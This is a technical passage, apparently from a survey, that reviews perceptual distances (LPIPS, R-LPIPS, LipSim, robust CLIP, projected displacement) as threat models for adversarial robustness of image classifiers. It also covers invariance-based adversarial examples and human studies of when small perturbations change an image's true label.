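The link between non-robust features and human perception depends on how different two images look to a person, which neither a norm nor a band of frequencies measures. Ilyas and colleagues assumed that no change inside their ℓ2 ball affects how people classify an image. Other researchers have tried to replace the ball with a distance that matches perception, so that the adversary may make exactly the changes people don't notice.

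### Why a norm is a poor proxy

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) compared norms with human perception. According to *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), it showed that norm-based threat models approximate human perception poorly. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the claim that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

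A small ℓ2 distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look the same. Small shifts and rotations show that it is not necessary, because they can move an image far in ℓ2 while barely changing how it looks. It is not sufficient because an adversary can concentrate a small budget in one place. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and colour values between 0 and 1, an adversary can shift all three values of one pixel by 0.29, which leaves a visible dot on a plain grey image. The same budget moves each value by only 0.009 when spread over a whole CIFAR-10 image.

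Laidlaw and colleagues start from a true perceptual distance d*, which measures how different two images appear to people. People cannot tell two images apart if their distance is below some threshold ε*, which may vary with the image. The perceptual threat model for an image x contains every image x̃ with d*(x, x̃) ≤ ε*. This set is narrower than the unrestricted threat model, which allows any change that leaves the true label intact. Only the unrestricted model allows a bright sticker on a photograph of a dog, because people notice the sticker but still see a dog.

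### LPIPS and the neural perceptual threat model

Nobody can compute d* without asking people, and an attack has to check the distance at every step. Laidlaw and colleagues use a stand-in called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and others introduced in 2018. It compares what two images do inside a neural network that someone has trained to classify images:

1. Run each image through the network and record the activations, which are the outputs of its internal units, at several layers.
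2. At every position in a layer, scale the list of activations to an ℓ2 length of one.
3. Divide each layer's activations by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and join all the layers into one long list φ(x).
4. The distance is d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

The original version of LPIPS also gives the activations weights learned from human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out. The neural perceptual threat model contains every image within a chosen LPIPS distance ε of the original image.

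The LPIPS threat model applies the ℓ2 norm to activations instead of pixels, so the dual-norm formula carries over in part. If a feature is a weighted sum of activations, w·φ(x), the adversary can lower its agreement with the label by at most ε·‖w‖₂. The adversary may achieve less, because not every list of activations comes from a real image. Simple functions of the chosen network's activations are therefore the natural candidates for robust features under LPIPS, just as pooled sums of pixels were under ℓ1.

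In the version that compares five layers of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, two images can be at most √10, or about 3.2, apart. A bound of 0.5, spread evenly, lets the adversary rotate the list of activations at each position by about 13 degrees.

The shape of the allowed set in pixel space depends on the image. For a small perturbation δ, the LPIPS distance is approximately ‖Jδ‖₂, where J is the matrix of rates at which the activations change with each pixel value at that image. The adversary can therefore move much further in directions to which the network hardly responds than in other directions.

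Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks for this set. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) repeatedly takes the most harmful step of a given LPIPS size, which it approximates as ‖Jδ‖₂. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) instead subtracts a penalty from the attacker's objective when the distance exceeds ε, and raises the penalty until the distance no longer does.

### How closely LPIPS follows people

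To test whether LPIPS matches perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed pairs of images to participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each pair was a photograph from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and an adversarial version of that photograph. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, then said whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. The table gives the share of pairs that participants called different at the two higher strengths.

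| Attack | Middle bound | Called different | Largest bound | Called different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 11% | 8/255 | 39% |
| ℓ2 | 4.7 | 12% | 9.4 | 51% |
| JPEG (changes to compressed-image values) | 0.125 | 16% | 0.25 | 51% |
| Warping | 0.05 | 17% | 0.1 | 37% |
| Recolouring | 0.06 | 42% | 0.12 | 75% |
| PPGD, by AlexNet LPIPS | 0.5 | 9% | 1 | 25% |
| LPA, by AlexNet LPIPS | 0.5 | 27% | 1 | 45% |

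Participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which sets the baseline.

For each attack, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Even a network with random weights matched people's judgments better than the ℓ2 distance did.

The 0.94 correlation is between averages, so it shows that LPIPS ranks kinds of attack well. But a threat model has to decide whether each image is allowed, and the averages don't show how often LPIPS gets an individual pair wrong. The two perceptual attacks, PPGD and LPA, both had an LPIPS limit of 0.5, but people noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD, possibly because LPA uses more of the allowed distance. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the LPA images as imperceptible, but participants noticed 27% of them, so the set contains changes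 that people can see.

### Training against perceptual attacks

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS ball as the set of allowed perturbations. In one version, a separate AlexNet measures the distance. In the other, called self-bounded, the network being trained measures it with its own activations, so the threat model changes as the network learns.

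Laidlaw and colleagues tested the resulting networks against attacks that PAT had not used. Union accuracy on ImageNet-100 covers the five attacks other than PPGD and LPA, at the middle bounds above. On CIFAR-10 it covers four of these, leaving out JPEG, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 1. All networks are ResNet-50s, and LPA is limited to an AlexNet LPIPS distance of 0.5.

| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring | Union | LPA |
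|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ImageNet-100* | | | | | | | |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | | | | |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
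| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

On ImageNet-100, self-bounded PAT reached a union accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. On CIFAR-10, both versions of PAT matched or beat a network trained on the worst of the four test attacks, and took about a quarter of the training time.

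Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by measuring how far each attack's adversarial images are from the originals. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances varied enormously between attacks, while the LPIPS distances were similar. A norm ball large enough to cover warping and recolouring would be far too large for training to succeed, but an LPIPS ball of moderate size covers nearly all the attacks.

Compared with ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, AlexNet-bounded PAT raised accuracy under warping from 4.8% to 64.5%, but it lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 49.0% to 28.7% and accuracy on unmodified images from 86.8% to 71.6%. Like training against ℓ1 or rotations, PAT makes a network rely on a different set of features. Some features that help under ℓ∞ evidently lose their value when the adversary can use an LPIPS ball, while features that survive warping become more useful.

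Few of the features that PAT networks rely on are robust across the whole LPIPS ball. The strongest perceptual attack, LPA, left the best CIFAR-10 network with 9.8% accuracy and the best ImageNet-100 network with 2.4%. The subset rule can't explain the networks' good results against warping and recolouring, because it applies only when a network is robust on the larger set.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report that nearly all images vulnerable to ℓ2 or warping attacks were vulnerable to LPA, and present this as evidence that the perceptual threat model nearly contains the others. But LPA succeeds on almost every image, so nearly all images vulnerable to any other attack would also be vulnerable to it. Shared vulnerable images are also weaker evidence than shared perturbations, since two attacks can succeed on the same image with quite different changes.

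### The choice of network and bound

Replacing a norm with LPIPS introduces new choices, including which network computes the distance. AlexNet gives distances about twice as large as a ResNet-50 does, so Laidlaw and colleagues attacked a PAT-trained ImageNet-100 network with a limit of 0.5 under AlexNet and 0.25 under the network's own activations. They ran LPA with two methods of projecting images back into the allowed set. The lower of the two accuracies was 39.6% with distances computed from the network's own activations and 2.4% with AlexNet distances. Many of the network's features are therefore robust under one LPIPS ball and non-robust under another that is nominally about the same size after adjusting for scale.

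Part of the reason may be that a self-bounded adversary has to change the network's activations to change its answer, and those changes use up the adversary's budget. Bounding the adversary with an external network creates no such link. The self-bounded version comes close to testing whether a network's answer is stable when its own activations are stable, which is a weaker requirement than stability under changes people don't notice.

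The size of the bound also affects which attacks a network resists. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with AlexNet-based PAT, one with a bound of 0.7 and the other with a bound of 1.0. The larger bound raised accuracy under warping from 33.2% to 64.5%, but lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 35.5% to 28.7% and accuracy on unmodified images from 80.0% to 71.6%.

The larger limit also explains some of the success against unseen attacks. Measured with AlexNet, the test attacks lay at an average distance of 1.13, only 13% beyond a training limit of 1.0. For self-bounded PAT, they lay 76% beyond the limit on average. With a limit of 0.7, the attacks would lie about 61% beyond it by AlexNet's measure, and AlexNet-bounded PAT had a union accuracy of 16.7%, compared with 27.8% at a limit of 1.0. Self-bounded PAT had a union accuracy of 21.9%.

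A human study can help to set these choices. Unlike a norm, it offers a common scale for comparing an ℓ∞ radius with a degree of warping. Someone still has to decide what share of people may notice a change before it is excluded from the threat model. If the limit is 10%, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 4/255 is near it, and if the limit is 40%, an attack of radius 8/255 is near it.

### Misleading a learned distance

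LPIPS relies on a neural network, and neural networks have adversarial examples. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily an attacker can change a distance without changing how the images look. They used BAPPS, a dataset in which people chose which of two distorted versions of an image was closer to the original, and kept the 12,227 cases in which everyone agreed. They then altered the version that a given metric placed closer until the metric placed it further away than the other.

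The projected gradient descent attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly less than 4/255. Another attack changed a single pixel. SSIM is an older formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and DISTS is a learned metric designed to tolerate differences in texture. The shares of cases in which each metric still agrees with people are calculated from Ghildyal and Liu's counts.

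| Metric | No attack | Projected gradient descent | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 79.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 37.5% | 66.2% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 72.4% | 30.6% |

LPIPS matches people's judgments much better than the ℓ2 distance does without an attack, but much worse under attack. Other metrics partly share this weakness. Ghildyal and Liu made images by combining a warp designed against AlexNet-based LPIPS with a little added noise. These images reversed between 10% and 43% of the correct choices of 18 other metrics, although none were designed for those metrics. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible and did not run a new study with participants.

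These attacks make the distance between images that look alike too large. If the LPIPS ball leaves out changes that people can't see, a feature can be robust under the neural perceptual threat model and still fail under the true perceptual threat model. In the human study, people noticed some of the changes inside the ball, so the ball also includes changes it should leave out. Norms have both of these faults too, although LPIPS makes smaller errors on ordinary distortions.

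Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, showed the same overstatement on ImageNet-100. They searched for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.05 that increased the LPIPS distance as much as possible, and for nearly every image the distance exceeded 0.5, the limit used in most tests of PAT. They call a change of 0.05 nearly imperceptible. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, however, 0.05 is about 13/255, and the participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed 39% of ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. Some of these images may therefore belong outside a perceptual ball, so Ghildyal and Liu's smaller perturbations are stronger evidence.

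### Making the distance itself robust

Ghazanfari and colleagues responded with R-LPIPS, which keeps AlexNet's activations but relearns the weights on them using adversarially perturbed BAPPS images. The improvement was modest. On images distorted by neural networks, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 on one of the two versions lowered the score for agreement with people from 83.5 to 70.0 for LPIPS, and from 83.0 to 75.2 for R-LPIPS. On colourised images, R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS under the same attack.

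Setting the adversary's limit with R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS lowered the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks trained with PAT. The limit was 0.5 under both distances. The AlexNet-bounded network's accuracy fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. The self-bounded network's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 3.1% under PPGD and from 2.1% to 0.0% under LPA.

Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that PAT networks are highly vulnerable to the new attacks. In their measurements, however, perturbations with LPIPS distances above 0.5 had very small R-LPIPS distances, so an R-LPIPS ball of 0.5 includes many changes that an LPIPS ball of 0.5 excludes. Without a study of how visible the new perturbations are, it is unclear whether the drop in robustness comes from R-LPIPS matching perception better or from its ball being larger.

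In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built a distance with a mathematical guarantee. They trained a network f to imitate DreamSim, a metric that combines three large vision networks and that its designers had tuned on human judgements. They constrained f so that its output always has an ℓ2 length of one and never moves further in ℓ2 than the input does (f is 1-Lipschitz). The distance is d(x₁, x₂) = 1 − f(x₁)·f(x₂).

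If an attacker adds δ to x₁, the distance changes by the inner product of f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁) and f(x₂). The change in f has length at most ‖δ‖₂, and f(x₂) has length one, so the distance changes by at most ‖δ‖₂. The guarantee holds for every attack with a small ℓ2 size, including attacks not yet invented.

The same constraints partly determine what an adversary may do when LipSim is the threat model. Because f(x₁) and f(x₂) are unit vectors, 1 − f(x₁)·f(x₂) is half the squared distance between them, so an ℓ2 change of size r produces a LipSim distance of at most r²/2. A LipSim ball of size 0.125 therefore contains the whole ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. By the subset rule, every feature robust in that LipSim ball is also robust at the ℓ2 radius that Ilyas and colleagues used. Because of this bound, LipSim must treat any small ℓ2 change as small, even one that people would notice.

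Both robust metrics lost some agreement with people on unmodified images, according to Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), who found a way to avoid this in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They used CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The similarity of its internal descriptions of two images makes a good perceptual distance. They adversarially fine-tuned CLIP's image network on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, so that small perturbations changed its descriptions as little as possible. They then tested it on NIGHTS, a set of synthetic images for which people had again chosen the version closer to a reference. For one size of network, agreement with people rose from 85.1% to 91.1% on unmodified images, from 0.0% to 71.8% under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 4/255, and from 0.1% to 70.6% under an ℓ2 attack of radius 3.

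The result is evidence that norm-based training has some connection with perception. Training a network to resist small ℓ∞ changes brought its similarity judgments closer to people's, as one would expect if many of the features that such changes can reverse are features people don't use. The improvement was 3 to 7 points across the networks tested. On BAPPS, though, the same network's accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was only 20.3%, so robustness also depends on the kind of comparison.

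A distance can only be called robust with respect to a set of perturbations that must not change it much. For all three metrics, each group chose an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball as that set, although perceptual distance was meant to replace such balls. Croce and colleagues use their ℓ2 test as a stand-in for unseen threat models and note that a perceptual metric should ideally be robust to all of them.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) explains a classifier by gradually changing images, and measures perceptual change with the features of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compares attacks using LPIPS and DISTS, but treats a lower value only as lower measured distortion, not as a sign that people can't see the change.

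### A distance that depends on the task

Muthukumar and colleagues define distance by what would change the label, and leave perception out. Their threat model, projected displacement, starts from the true labelling of all images. At an image x, a direction u is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let g(x, u) be the distance along u at which the label first changes. The threat of a perturbation δ is

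max{ max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u) : u unsafe at x },

where δ·u is how far δ moves the image along u. A threat of 0.5 means that the perturbation goes at most halfway to the edge of the class in any unsafe direction.

Unlike a norm, this distance depends on the image and on the direction of the change, so δ and −δ can have different threats. Every perturbation that changes the true label has a threat above 1, whereas a norm ball of fixed radius may include such perturbations. This is because if x + δ has a new label, the direction of δ is unsafe and the label changes before the full length of δ, so the ratio for that direction exceeds 1. A classifier can therefore be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at a threat of 1, and the label itself is a robust feature under this threat model.

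Harmless changes can also have a threat above 1. In the earlier example, images of one class contain a white stroke two pixels wide and those of the other class are blank. Fading the stroke out is an unsafe direction, and the label changes shortly before the stroke is gone. Moving the stroke two pixels sideways empties all 40 of its old pixels, which changes the image as much in the fading direction as removing the stroke would. The shift therefore has a threat slightly above 1, although the stroke is still there. A feature that detects the stroke only at its original position could be robust at a threat of 1 and still fail under a small shift.

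Computing g(x, u) exactly would require the true label of every possible image, which would mean the task was already solved. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore approximate it from training data. They pick 50 representative images of each class, treat the direction from x to every representative x̃ of another class as unsafe, and assume that the label changes halfway, at ½·‖x̃ − x‖₂. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this gives 49,950 unsafe directions for each image.

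With these settings, a perturbed image is allowed, meaning its threat is at most 1, exactly when it is at least as close to x in ℓ2 distance as it is to every representative of another class. The threat model thus compares pixel ℓ2 distances instead of using a fixed radius. If the blank image is a representative, moving the stroke by two pixels has a threat of 2, the same as erasing it.

The approximation also ignores changes in many directions. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so more than 100,000 independent directions are perpendicular to all 49,950 unsafe ones, and changes along these have zero threat at any size. Heavy random noise gets a low threat because random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. A feature that depends only on the zero-threat directions can therefore be non-robust however strong its signal is, up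 to the limits on pixel values.

Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether the projected displacement threat separates harmless from harmful changes. They applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity to 5,000 ImageNet images, and compared the average threats with those of changes that turn an image into one of another class. Many harmless corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ as the harmful changes, so no ℓ∞ radius could separate the two. A threshold of 1 for projected displacement separated most of the corruptions from the harmful changes, as did a threshold of 0.25 for DreamSim, which needs large pretrained networks.

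As with LPIPS, these are averages, and single images can behave differently. In the paper's example, a photograph of rose hips, four changes have the same ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Projected displacement is 0.38 for extra colour saturation, 0.82 for noise and 3.16 for a change to another class, which is the desired order. For motion blur it is 1.30, above the threshold, although the picture still shows rose hips.

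Users can also adapt the distance to the classifier's task. One variant counts only changes to the pixels of the main object. In one example, switching from the standard version to this variant lowers the threat of a corrupted background from 1.4 to 0.0 and raises that of a corrupted object from 0.68 to 1.78. A background texture that predicts the label can therefore be robust under the standard version and non-robust under this variant, even though the images and labels are the same. Another variant uses a hierarchy of word meanings, so that moving an image of a foxhound towards a wolfhound counts as a greater threat than moving it equally far towards a fire engine. The classifier then has to resist less of the change between the two breeds.

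The choice of distance also affects comparisons between whole networks. Muthukumar and colleagues attacked six networks from RobustBench at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, then moved the perturbed images into the set allowed by projected displacement. The accuracy of the strongest network, a large ConvNeXt, rose from 25% to 32%. XCiT-L12, the weakest under ℓ∞ alone, rose from 4% to 17% and overtook a network that rose from 5% to 13%. Accuracy could not fall, because the combined set is a subset of the ℓ∞ ball. Some of the increase may come from a weaker attack, since the search for harmful perturbations did not account for the extra limit.

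## Features that survive changes of meaning

A threat model can be too wide as well as too narrow. If it allows a change that turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, a classifier that withstands every allowed change must still label the resulting 5 as a 3. The usual test counts this as a success because it compares the classifier's output with the original label. Muthukumar and colleagues designed their distance to exclude such changes, but a norm ball can include them.

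In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) needed true labels for images that appear in no dataset. They therefore assumed an oracle, a function that gives the true label of any input, or "no label" if no class fits. For handwritten digits, the oracle represents human judgement, and their experiments used the answer that enough human judges agreed on.

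### Two ways to fail

Take an image x that a classifier labels correctly, and an altered image within distance ε of it. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversarial example:

- In a *sensitivity adversarial example*, the classifier changes its answer. This is the ordinary kind, and counting it as an error assumes that the oracle's label has stayed the same.
- In an *invariance adversarial example*, the oracle's label changes to another class and the classifier keeps its answer.

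The limit ε matters in the second definition because without it, any ordinary picture of a 3 that the classifier calls an 8 would count as an altered 8.

Let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that moves x into another class. A classifier that is robust at a radius below ε* has no invariance adversarial examples within that radius. It may still fail on larger changes that leave the class the same. It could resist those too, as people do, but training at the smaller radius doesn't require this. A classifier that is robust at a radius above ε* must be wrong on at least one image within that radius. Because ε* differs between images, a single radius for a whole dataset can be too small for some images and too large for others.

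The definition of a robust feature has the same weakness, since it compares the feature's value on the perturbed input with the original input's label. In a task with two equally common classes, if the adversary can change the true label of more than half of the inputs, the true label itself counts as a non-robust feature.

### A distance that agrees with the oracle

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. Their Lemma 4 says that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. For digits, the proof amounts to this:

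1. Suppose that someone has an aligned distance. Collect ten labelled pictures, one of each digit.
2. Take any new picture of a digit, say a 7. One of the ten labelled pictures is also a 7, and the other nine have different labels. By alignment, the 7 is the closest.
3. The rule "give the label of the closest of the ten pictures" is therefore right for every picture of a digit. (An eleventh example would be needed for pictures that show no digit.)
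4. In the other direction, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance. Set the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and to 1 if it does not.

Alignment is a very strong condition. Under an aligned distance, a photograph of a black dog on a beach must be closer to a drawing of a white poodle than to the same beach photograph with a cat in the dog's place. No measure of how alike two pictures look would have this property, so even the true perceptual distance that Laidlaw and colleagues hoped to approximate would be misaligned. The lemma therefore rules out easy access to a distance that could classify images by itself. But avoiding invariance adversarial examples does not require such a distance. It takes only a ball small enough to exclude label changes, and any norm provides one around an image with a clear label. Many harmless changes lie outside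 that ball, however, and a set containing exactly the harmless changes would again require the oracle.

### Turning digits into other digits

Tramèr and colleagues looked for label changes inside the balls that researchers use on MNIST, which they considered the only image dataset on which networks were robust at sizeable radii. They used ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts the pixels that change, regardless of how much each one changes.

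The method does not use the network under test. For each digit, it searches the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, after small rotations, shifts, shears and resizing. For ℓ∞, it then moves every pixel towards that digit by at most the radius. For ℓ0, it groups the pixels that differ into clusters and tries changing different subsets of them. A generative model picks the result that looks most like a real digit, which halves the number of changed pixels on average. The method assumes that a slight rotation or shift is less likely to change what people read than a norm-bounded perturbation is, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains of an earlier version.

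They generated 100 examples for each norm and radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a label other than the original.

| Images | People agreed on a new label |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| ℓ0, generated | 55% |
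| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, generated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, generated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, handmade | 88% |

The successful ℓ0 examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The jump between the two handmade ℓ∞ sets probably comes from contrast. As the radius grows, the faintest old stroke drops from 0.7 to 0.6 and the brightest new one rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the old digit and the new one can be almost the same grey. A small increase in radius can therefore turn a threat model whose perturbations are mostly harmless into one whose perturbations mostly change the label.

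The "ordinary attack" columns in the next table show how often each network kept the original label under sensitivity attacks. The "agreement" columns show how often it gave the new label on the images that people had relabelled. Binary-ABS is a published defence for MNIST.

| Network | Ordinary ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | Ordinary ℓ0 attack, 25 pixels | Agreement, ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
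| Standard training | 0% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 radius 2 | 1% | 5% | 40% | 27% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 63% | 47% |

The two networks that resist ordinary ℓ∞ attacks never recognised the new digit in the ℓ∞ images. Every defended network agreed with people less often than the undefended one did, on both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ0 images. The ℓ∞ figures appear to come from only 21 images, so one image changes them by about five percentage points, but the ℓ0 figures come from 55.

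Developers of one network had proved that it classifies at least 87% of the MNIST test images correctly under every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.4 or less. On the 100 generated examples at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with the human judges on 63% of them according to the results section of Tramèr and colleagues' paper, or 60% according to the introduction. On the handmade examples it agreed with the judges 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. A network that always kept the original label would score about the same, because people had settled on a new label for 37% of the generated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it is about the original labels, which no longer fit many of the perturbed images.

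The harm also began at radii well below those that make it unavoidable. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people on relabelled images fell as the radius rose, even for radii under 0.1. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under ordinary attacks of size 0.3, yet it did worse than the undefended network on the images that people had relabelled at 0.3 and above. Insensitivity to meaning therefore extends beyond the training radius, even though robustness stops near it.

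### Overly robust features

These networks do surprisingly well on ordinary test images. A network that ignores the difference between a 3 and a 5 would be expected to make mistakes on real 3s and 5s.

Gaps in the dataset partly explain this. A network can fit its training images robustly at a given radius only if no two images with different labels lie within that radius of each other. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the dataset lacks the in-between images that would cause a conflict. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite supply of such digits might not contain their examples.

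The network also needs features that work on new test images. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the data must contain overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset and survive perturbations large enough to change the true label. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 1/2. In general this count should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, since people write thin 8s and thick 1s, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well. An ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.4 cannot move a black or white pixel past 1/2, so it cannot change the count on purely black and white images. The ℓ1 adversary with radius 10 can push 19 black pixels above 1/2, so the feature is more fragile under that norm.

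They also built a small mathematical example. A hidden value z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input number is z/2, and the oracle's label is its sign. The second number equals z or −z, and matches z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2. The remaining d numbers are Gaussian with mean z/√d and variance k. In the world at large k is big, say 100, and the second number matches z only 50.5% of the time. The people who collect a dataset tend to discard unusual inputs, which in the example lowers k to just above 1 and makes accidental patterns look reliable. With k = 1.1 and d = 10,000, and leaving aside a little label noise in the original example, three features of the collected data compare as follows:

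| Feature | Correlation with the label | ℓ∞ radius at which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the 10,000 weak numbers | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Sign of the first number, which defines the label | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sign of the second number, an accident of collection | 0.91 | 1 |

The sum of the weak numbers behaves like feature B. Below a radius of 0.5, both of the other features are robust. Between 0.5 and 1, the feature that defines the label is non-robust, but the accidental one is still robust. At a radius of 0.99, a classifier that uses only the accidental feature, the second number, has about 95% robust accuracy by the dataset's labels, yet an adversary can make it disagree with the oracle on every input. No ℓ∞ radius makes the label-defining feature robust and the accidental one non-robust.

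### What data augmentation fixed

In this example, anyone who knows that the second number is irrelevant can easily fix the problem by randomising that number during training, a form of data augmentation. This removes its correlation with the label, so only the first number reliably predicts the label.

Tramèr and colleagues tried the equivalent on MNIST by training networks against an adversary that first rotated and shifted each digit slightly and then added ℓ∞ noise. Rotation and shifting bring digits of different classes closer together in pixel space, as the search for invariance examples had done. Robustness at large radii became harder to learn, which is desirable because some images at those radii really have changed class. The augmented networks agreed with people more often on the relabelled images, but those trained at large ℓ∞ radii still did worse than an undefended network.

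Another option is to train on label-changing images directly, but this again requires an oracle to label them. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes networks retrained on 500 such images, each labelled with the most common answer from ten people, and compares this with using the original digit's label. Using the original label needs no labellers, but it teaches the network the wrong answer wherever the meaning has changed.

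### Photographs at the standard radius

An ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 is much larger than the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues expected their trade-off to appear in photographs too once networks became robust enough. They gave an ImageNet example in which an ℓ2 change of size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible.

For some time researchers treated perturbations of 8/255 as too small to change what an image shows. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, assumed that no perturbation of this size changes the label of a CIFAR-10 image, that some of 16/255 do, and that many of 32/255 do. They found that raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 5 to 16 points for four common forms of adversarial training. They attribute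 the loss to conflicting training signals, because at the larger radius the network is trained to answer "frog" for a picture that has begun to look like a deer.

Their method treats the two kinds of perturbation differently once the radius is large. To make examples that should keep their class, it penalises the attack for increasing the LPIPS distance. For examples that may have changed class, it trains the network towards a mixture of its predictions on the original and on an even more heavily perturbed version, so that the prediction can change with the image. They report better robustness than earlier methods at both 8/255 and 16/255. The method uses the network's own predictions in place of the oracle's, which works only to the extent that the network already classifies images as people do.

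In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that even perturbations limited to 8/255 can change an image's correct label. They trained a very large network on 500 million mostly synthetic images and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. From curves fitted to many smaller training runs, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% as networks and datasets grew. To see why it might stop there, they showed the 2,629 adversarial images that had fooled their best network to three people and to GPT-4, an AI model that can interpret images.

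An image counted as valid if two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images, or 7% of the whole test set, were invalid. Of these, 39% were called deceptive, meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In one, a horse had come to look like a dog. The rest showed no clear object. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

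The study is small, and all three people belonged to the research team. The attack also does not account for every human error. People got about 64% of the 2,629 images right, which was 25% lower than on the unmodified versions. They must have misread 11% to 15% of the unmodified versions too, depending on whether the 25% is a difference in percentage points or a relative decrease. However, the attack targeted the network. An attack designed to mislead people within the same ball would probably change more labels, so 7% is not an upper limit.

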